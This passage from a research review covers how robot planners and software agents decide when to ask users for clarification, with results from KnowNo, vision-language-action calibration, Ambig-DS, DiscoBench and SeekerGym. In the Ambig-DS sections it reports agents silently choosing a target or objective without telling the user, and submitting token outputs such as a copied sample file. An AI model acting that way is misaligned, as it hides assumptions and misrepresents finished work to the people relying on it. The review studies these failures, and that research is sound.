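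The test used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on 200 household tasks that included safety problems. The conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%. Success means that the robot's list included the action the user wanted.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary prompt for a list | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
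| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo almost exactly met its target, but it asked for help on about half of the clear tasks and was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted alone. The guarantee allows this because it covers the average over all tasks and doesn't limit errors among those where the robot doesn't ask. An ordinary prompt had nearly the same success rate with far fewer unnecessary questions. This kind of prompt had done worst in Ren and colleagues' simulations with PaLM 2.

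The direct version of introspective planning was best on every measure of error, but it has no guarantee, and its 400 worked examples were similar to the test tasks. The conformal versions may do worse because the options share a fixed total probability. If a user could reasonably mean any of three drinks, the right one may have a confidence of only 0.33, so the threshold must be lower than that. On a clear task, the robot will then ask a question if a wrong second option has a confidence of 0.35. Liang and colleagues tried a version that allows several valid answers, but it produced even longer lists of options.

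Other work changes the confidences themselves. *LBAP* (2024) combines them with an estimate of whether each action is feasible, which excludes actions that need an object missing from the scene. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller conformal sets and then calibrates it as usual. It reports substantially lower help rates than other training methods.

Harder instructions remain a problem for most of these methods. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. A robot should ask when the answer depends on the user's taste, as it does in 42% of the pairs. Otherwise it should usually rely on common sense, for example when deciding whether to wash vegetables for a salad. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 had a 79% success rate and an 80% help rate on its original tasks. On the new ones, KnowNo and two other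 conformal methods usually either asked for help on every task, clear or ambiguous, or never asked. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate in most cases.

That test used GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and older models, so current models may well do better. It also scored answers by looking for keywords from the intended action, so part of the poor result may come from proposals that lacked the right action or worded it differently. Changing the threshold can't fix either problem.

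### Where the guarantee stops

KnowNo partly solves the problem of missing proposals with a fifth option, "an option not listed here." If that option is the right answer and passes the threshold, the person can name the action. If it doesn't pass, the robot may carry out a wrong proposal without asking for help. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

New scenes must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the list contains the right action for 95% of clear instructions and 65% of ambiguous ones. If two thirds of the instructions are clear, the overall rate is 85%. In a home where only one third are clear, it falls to 75%. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the held-out examples with the robot's future user. Labelling 400 of them took about 1.5 hours for single steps and 4 hours for whole plans.

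The guarantee covers the choice of action, but not the components before and after the planner. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. Errors in perception can be harder to notice. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the planner's input includes only one bowl, so the instruction appears unambiguous and the robot doesn't ask for help. In the sorting test, the detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene. The measured success rate therefore leaves out some errors the robot would make in an ordinary kitchen.

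This is the same problem as with an interval that is correct only when the previous stage is correct. One remedy is again to calibrate the whole system, using held-out scenes that include the detector's real mistakes and counting a task as successful only if the robot completes it. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024) describes another, which is to pass the detector's uncertainty to the planner, for example as samples.

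Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, keep two separate scores, so that the robot can respond to each problem differently. The perception score is

$$u_p = \text{share of held-out images with } 1 - f(\text{true object}) \le 1 - f_2,$$

where f₂ is the second-highest confidence for the current image. If the detector gives 0.7 to a plastic bowl and 0.2 to a metal one, and 93% of the held-out images have a value of at most 0.8, the score is 0.93. A low score makes the robot look again instead of asking the user, who can't know what the camera failed to see. The second score estimates the probability that the plan obeys a set of formal rules, such as stopping for pedestrians.

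In tests of real and simulated ground robots, this approach and further training on confident examples reduced variability in the results by up to 40% and increased how often plans met their rules by up to 5%. Bhatt and colleagues go too far in describing the perception score as a lower bound on the probability of being right, because conformal prediction requires the developer to fix the error rate in advance, and here the error rate depends on the image.

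*Seeing is Believing* (2025) uses a vision-language model to estimate the state of the scene. Its planner can schedule actions in advance solely to gather information, such as taking another look. The paper demonstrates this on a real mobile robot and in synthetic tasks.

### Models that turn images directly into movements

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands without first producing a list of options that a person could choose from. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether the probabilities a model assigns to its commands predict success. They ran four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 trials for each combination of model and task set.

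OpenVLA represents each movement with seven tokens, one for each dimension, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. The confidence is the average probability of the chosen tokens, which can hide a low probability for one of them. If six tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the gripper token has 0.40, the confidence is still 0.91. The average also covers only the next movement, so it doesn't measure the chance of completing the task.

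When confidence was measured before the first movement, all four models had better Brier scores on task sets where they succeeded more often. Calibration error was also lower on those task sets for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but not clearly so for UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens correspond less directly to movements.

In OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. By then, a robot that has failed may have knocked a bottle over and still have high confidence in its next movement. Lin and colleagues found that language-model agents also became more overconfident late in long runs. The middle of the task may be the best time to check a robot's confidence, if it hasn't yet touched anything fragile.

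Zollo and Zemel tried this on the wine-bottle task with a threshold that changed during the run. In one trial, confidence fell below the threshold before the robot touched the bottle it later knocked down, so stopping then would have prevented the accident. In another, the rule would have interrupted a successful grasp. These are single examples, and the rule used the final length of each run, which a robot in use wouldn't know in advance.

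Rewording the instruction gives better confidence estimates without retraining. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and averaged the robot's confidence over them. This reduced calibration error in five of six settings, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The robot still followed the original wording, so its success rate did not change.

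The robots in these experiments didn't ask questions, but Zollo and Zemel describe a 2026 system by Yuan and colleagues that does, and that distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If the instruction is unclear, it asks the user a question in words. If it is uncertain how to carry out the movement, it asks a person to intervene in the movement itself, since a clearer instruction wouldn't help it grip the bowl.

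## Software agents given incomplete tasks: do they ask when they should?

A person can often see a robot reach for the wrong bowl, but a software agent that misreads its task may return a finished result hours later that shows no sign of the mistake. Suppose a manager asks an agent to predict which customers will leave, using a table with one column for cancelled contracts and another for customers who stopped buying. The agent can train a working model to predict either column, and no error message will appear if it picks the wrong one.

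### Two asking rates and the cost of a question

To test whether an agent notices such gaps, researchers take a complete task, remove one piece of information that the agent needs, and measure how often the agent asks a question on each version. An agent under-asks if it asks too rarely when the task is incomplete, and over-asks if it asks too often when the task is complete.

As with a robot's help rate, neither rate is enough alone, because an agent can score 100% on incomplete tasks by always asking, or a perfect 0% on complete tasks by never asking.

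How high each rate should be depends on what questions and errors cost. Let q be the probability that the task is incomplete, L the average loss from guessing when it is, and c the cost of a question. If the answer is always right, asking has a positive value of information when

$$q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

With two equally plausible columns, a guess is wrong half the time. If a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected loss from guessing, L, is 0.5. If asking a question lowers the value by 0.1, it is worth asking whenever the chance that the task is incomplete exceeds 0.2.

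The same costs determine how much an agent gains from its questions. If a share π of all tasks is incomplete, and the agent asks on a share r of the incomplete tasks and a share f of the complete ones, its average gain over never asking is

$$\pi\,r\,(L-c) - (1-\pi)\,f\,c.$$

### Removing the target or the objective

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired test to data-science agents, using tasks in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. In 51 pairs, the incomplete version leaves out which column the agent should predict (the target). In 61 others, it leaves out how the predictions will be scored (the objective).

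In one target task, the agent must predict how many bicycles people will rent each hour. The complete version names the column "count". In the incomplete version, the request is only to "predict value", and the table has two candidate columns, val_1 and val_2. One is the original count and the other is a decoy.

The test works only if the decoy is hard to spot. To make one, Stoisser and colleagues score each row using features only weakly related to the true target, then reassign the target's values to the rows in the order of those scores. The decoy therefore contains the same values as the true target, but in different rows. They also add noise until the features predict both columns about equally well. Six methods of guessing the true column, including asking leading language models, were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance.

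The objective tasks change only the wording. In one, the agent must decide whether aerial photographs show a cactus. The complete version specifies AUROC as the score, so the agent should submit probabilities. The incomplete version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent that assumes the score is accuracy may submit only 0s and 1s, which loses the ranking that AUROC measures.

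### What agents did without a chance to ask

Stoisser and colleagues first ran five models on the incomplete tasks without inviting questions. The agents trained on the wrong target in 39% to 63% of runs. This is close to the error rate from tossing a coin, so it is weak evidence of how carefully the agents chose.

The agents hardly ever warned the user, which is the stronger evidence of a problem. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of target runs, but its final answer never presented its choice as an assumption the user could correct. No model presented its choice this way in more than 4% of runs. In one run on the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns were casual and registered riders and predicted their sum. It scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 on the complete task.

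When the objective was missing, the agents almost never mentioned this in their working. In 5% to 18% of runs they optimised a different objective, and in another 8% to 49% they produced a token submission, such as a copy of the sample file. Stoisser and colleagues count both as silent failures under ambiguity, but the missing objective may not explain all the token submissions. When agents could ask a question, the rate of token submissions stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell only from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it fell from 21% to 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

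### How often they asked

In the next test, the agent could inspect the data and then write either one question of up to 50 words or "NONE". Another language model, which had the missing information, answered only what the agent had literally asked.

Stoisser and colleagues compared two instructions. The permissive one allowed the agent to ask a question. The conservative one told the agent to ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and added that needless questions carried a penalty. Each cell below gives the asking rate, in percent, on incomplete tasks and then on complete tasks.

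| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Objective, permissive | Objective, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

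Under the conservative instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled missing targets nearly perfectly and missing objectives fairly well. GPT-5.4, another leading model, never asked about a missing objective, so general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to ask.

Most of the needless questions were unrelated to gaps in the task. Under the permissive instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about style in 88% of its runs on complete target tasks. Gemini 3 Flash made requests outside the test's scope, such as asking for modelling advice, in 85% of its runs on complete objective tasks.

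Under the conservative instruction, agents that failed usually picked a default without mentioning it. When the objective was missing, both GPT-5.4 models did this in every run and Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 97% of runs. Agents rarely asked about the wrong topic, but such questions still count as asking. Gemini 3 Flash asked few questions when the objective was missing, and half of them were about something else.

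These rates may reflect the instruction as much as the agent. On both objectives and targets, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked every time under the permissive instruction, whether or not the task was complete. Under the conservative instruction, its asking rate on objectives fell to 5% for complete and incomplete tasks alike, so it did not distinguish them under either instruction. But on targets, it still asked on 67% of incomplete tasks and only 2% of complete ones. It could recognise many of the incomplete tasks, but the permissive instruction had hidden this ability. A single instruction can therefore make an agent look worse at recognising gaps than it is. Testing several instructions, from very permissive to very strict, would show how well the agent separates the two kinds of task, much as AUROC does for confidence.

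The best instruction also depends on how common incomplete tasks are. For GPT-5.4 on targets, the permissive instruction raised the asking rate by 61 percentage points over the conservative one, on both complete and incomplete tasks. The following gains and losses are relative to never asking, with L = 0.5 and c = 0.1 again, and they assume that every question on an incomplete task gets the missing information. If half of all tasks are incomplete, as in the benchmark, the permissive instruction gains 0.16 per task and the conservative one gains 0.06. If only one task in ten is incomplete, the permissive instruction loses 0.02 per task and the conservative one gains 0.01.

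### What the answer was worth

The table shows average scores on the complete task, on the incomplete task without a question, and on the incomplete task when the agent could ask. The two sets of tasks use different scales, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Model | Target: complete | Target: no question | Target: could ask | Objective: complete | Objective: no question | Objective: could ask |
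|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On target tasks, letting the models ask recovered 60% to 90% of the loss. GPT-5.4 still trained on the wrong column in 24% of runs, perhaps because it sometimes used its only question on something else. On objective tasks, three of the five models recovered the whole loss.

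It therefore seems more reasonable that GPT-5.4 didn't ask about missing objectives. The missing objective lowered its score by only 0.04, so asking would not have been worthwhile if the penalty for a question was larger than that. However, in the earlier runs without questions, GPT-5.4 never mentioned the missing objective in its reasoning, so it probably wasn't weighing the penalty for a question against the benefit.

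### A separate number for doubt about the request

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent is uncertain about its next action or about the request. If a user asks for "a shirt", the agent may be uncertain because there are hundreds of similar shirts or because the user hasn't given a size.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent write two numbers at each step. Action confidence is how confident the agent is that its next action will bring the task closer to completion. Request uncertainty is how much the request leaves open, from 0 (it has one correct reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent must ask for clarification if request uncertainty is 0.5 or more.

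Matsnev tested this in two simulated environments, the online shop WebShop and the household ALFWorld. In half of the tasks, he removed details such as a product's colour, or the object or container in a household request ("put a mug somewhere"). He scored the agents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (of the runs in which the agent asked a question, the share where the task was incomplete) and recall (of the incomplete tasks, the share on which the agent asked). The table gives averages over five models and, for comparison, results for an agent that always asks.

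| Method | WebShop F1 | ALFWorld F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence per step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence per step, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Action confidence and request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two-number method clearly beats the other prompts, but compared with always asking, it does worse on average in WebShop and no better in ALFWorld. Only GLM-4.7 beat always asking in WebShop, with an F1 of 0.76. GPT-5.1 asked on about 10% of the incomplete shopping tasks and about a quarter of the complete ones. Some of the "complete" requests may have left real choices open, since a request counts as complete if Matsnev removed nothing from it.

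It is also unclear whether separating the two numbers caused the improvement. The new method's prompt tells the agent to "be meticulous" and to consider whether the user has an unstated preference, while the other prompts only briefly remind it to ask for clarification when the goal is ambiguous. The extra instructions could have raised F1 on their own. A fairer test would give the same instructions to an agent that reports a single confidence.

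The added instructions may also distract the agent from its task. Across five benchmarks and five models, average task success fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two numbers. Some individual drops were much larger. DeepSeek-v3.2's success on the ALFWorld variant fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, although each figure comes from at most 100 tasks.

### When a question still helps

Even a good question may come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by supplying the missing information themselves at fixed points in 84 incomplete tasks. They turned off the agent's ability to ask, so its skill at noticing gaps didn't affect the result. They set the timing by how many actions the agent normally took on the complete version of each task.

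The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A task might be missing a goal, such as the format of the result, or an input, such as the location of the data. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether they can repair real software.

| Missing information | Complete from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
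|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the halfway point. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark usually comes after the first action. An agent that begins by producing the wrong file format may have little time left to start again. The benefit of receiving missing inputs declined more gradually, probably because the agent can find some of them by exploring.

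Gulati and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro, agents given the goal at the 90% mark had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 without it. This contradicts their claim that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs did coincide with lower success, but that result comes from only 28 combinations of task and model.

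Gulati and colleagues also gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model through 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool. They conclude that the models ask too late about goals. That may be true, but the timing of goal information made no reliable difference on this benchmark, where success was low even with complete instructions.

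### Searching instead of asking

An agent that notices several possible readings of a question may keep searching for the right one. Searching can rule out false readings, but if two fit the facts, it can't show which one the user means. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise this. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each require several searches and together contain 463 ambiguities, such as a description that fits two films or a ranking with no stated criterion. When the agent asks about an ambiguity, a simulated user gives a clue that resolves it.

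Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of ambiguous questions correctly when the prompt didn't mention possible ambiguity, and 53.1% when the prompt warned of it and encouraged clarifying questions. It answered 81.0% correctly on versions without the ambiguities, so the warning closed less than a third of the gap. It asked an average of 0.81 clarifying questions per task without the warning and 1.40 with it, while the average task contained 2.2 ambiguities.

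The warning raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% for the ten models tested with and without it. It also raised the average share of correct decisions about whether to ask from 59% to 69%, so it did more than make the models ask more often on every task. But Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the warning, and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Knowing when to ask is also different from asking useful questions. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of its clarifications led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 questions per task, and only 60.7% led to progress.

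Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at the ambiguous points. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Asking should have a large advantage, because the simulated user's clue is designed to identify the right answer. The small difference between the two kinds of guessing is weak evidence that extra searching hurts, since agents probably search more when a point is harder.

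### Estimating how much a search has missed

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing information. For example, someone who asks for everything relevant on a topic usually doesn't know how much there is to find. The agent then has to decide for itself when to stop searching, or at least tell the user how complete the search is.

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, all of whose contents are known. The agent receives a document's summary and writes search queries to find its passages. Completeness is the share of the document's passages that the agent finds within a fixed number of queries.

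The best models found 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia and 29.2% in the surveys. The six models were fairly old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current ones may find more. GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when its context held the full record of queries and results, and 42.5% when it held each passage only once.

The agent also estimates its own completeness. Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a 90% margin of error for this estimate. In a new search, the agent subtracts the margin from its estimate and stops if the result reaches the user's target:

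$$\text{estimate} - \text{margin} \ge \text{target}.$$

Suppose the margin is 0.15 and the user wants at least 80% of the relevant passages. An estimate of 0.85 gives a lower limit of only 0.70, so the search continues until the estimate reaches 0.95. A poorly calibrated model has a wider margin and must search for longer.

Kim and colleagues report that their intervals reached the 90% target for all six models on both sets of documents. However, coverage for an estimate made at a fixed point doesn't guarantee coverage when the agent stops. An agent that checks after every query is more likely to stop when its estimate happens to be too high. Calibrating on whole searches, as KnowNo does on whole plans, would avoid this. The rule also can't make up for poor searching. An agent that finds 42.5% of the passages should almost never meet an 80% target, so its estimate is more useful as a warning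 to the user that much is still missing.

### Simulated users and artificial gaps

All the tests that involve a user simulate the user's answers, which are truthful and immediate. A real manager may be busy, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. In the two-column example, the threshold for asking is a 0.2 chance that the task is incomplete. If the user names the right column only 80% of the time, that threshold rises to 0.33. Stoisser and colleagues accept that their scores with a question are an upper bound for real use, although they note that a longer conversation could recover more than a single question.

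Some simulated users also give a full answer no matter how poor the question is. In Matsnev's test, any request for clarification on an incomplete task reveals the full original goal, so an agent can succeed without knowing what is missing. This wouldn't work with a real customer. Ambig-DS and DiscoBench are more demanding because the agent must ask about the specific information it lacks.

Each incomplete task in Ambig-DS lacks one known item, which a short answer can supply. A real request may have several gaps, some of which don't affect the result, and the user may not have decided what they want. High asking rates on the benchmark therefore don't show that an agent would find the important gap in a real project.

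In Ambig-DS, the incomplete version of each target task renames the other columns as well as the target, so "season" and "humidity" become labels such as f_01 and f_02. An agent could learn to ask whenever a table looks odd, without noticing that the target is unclear. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the incomplete target tasks and none of the complete ones. On the objective tasks, where only the wording changes, every model asked less often about the gap under the conservative instruction. A third version of each target task, with the same anonymous columns but a clearly named target, would show how much of the asking was due to the strange labels.
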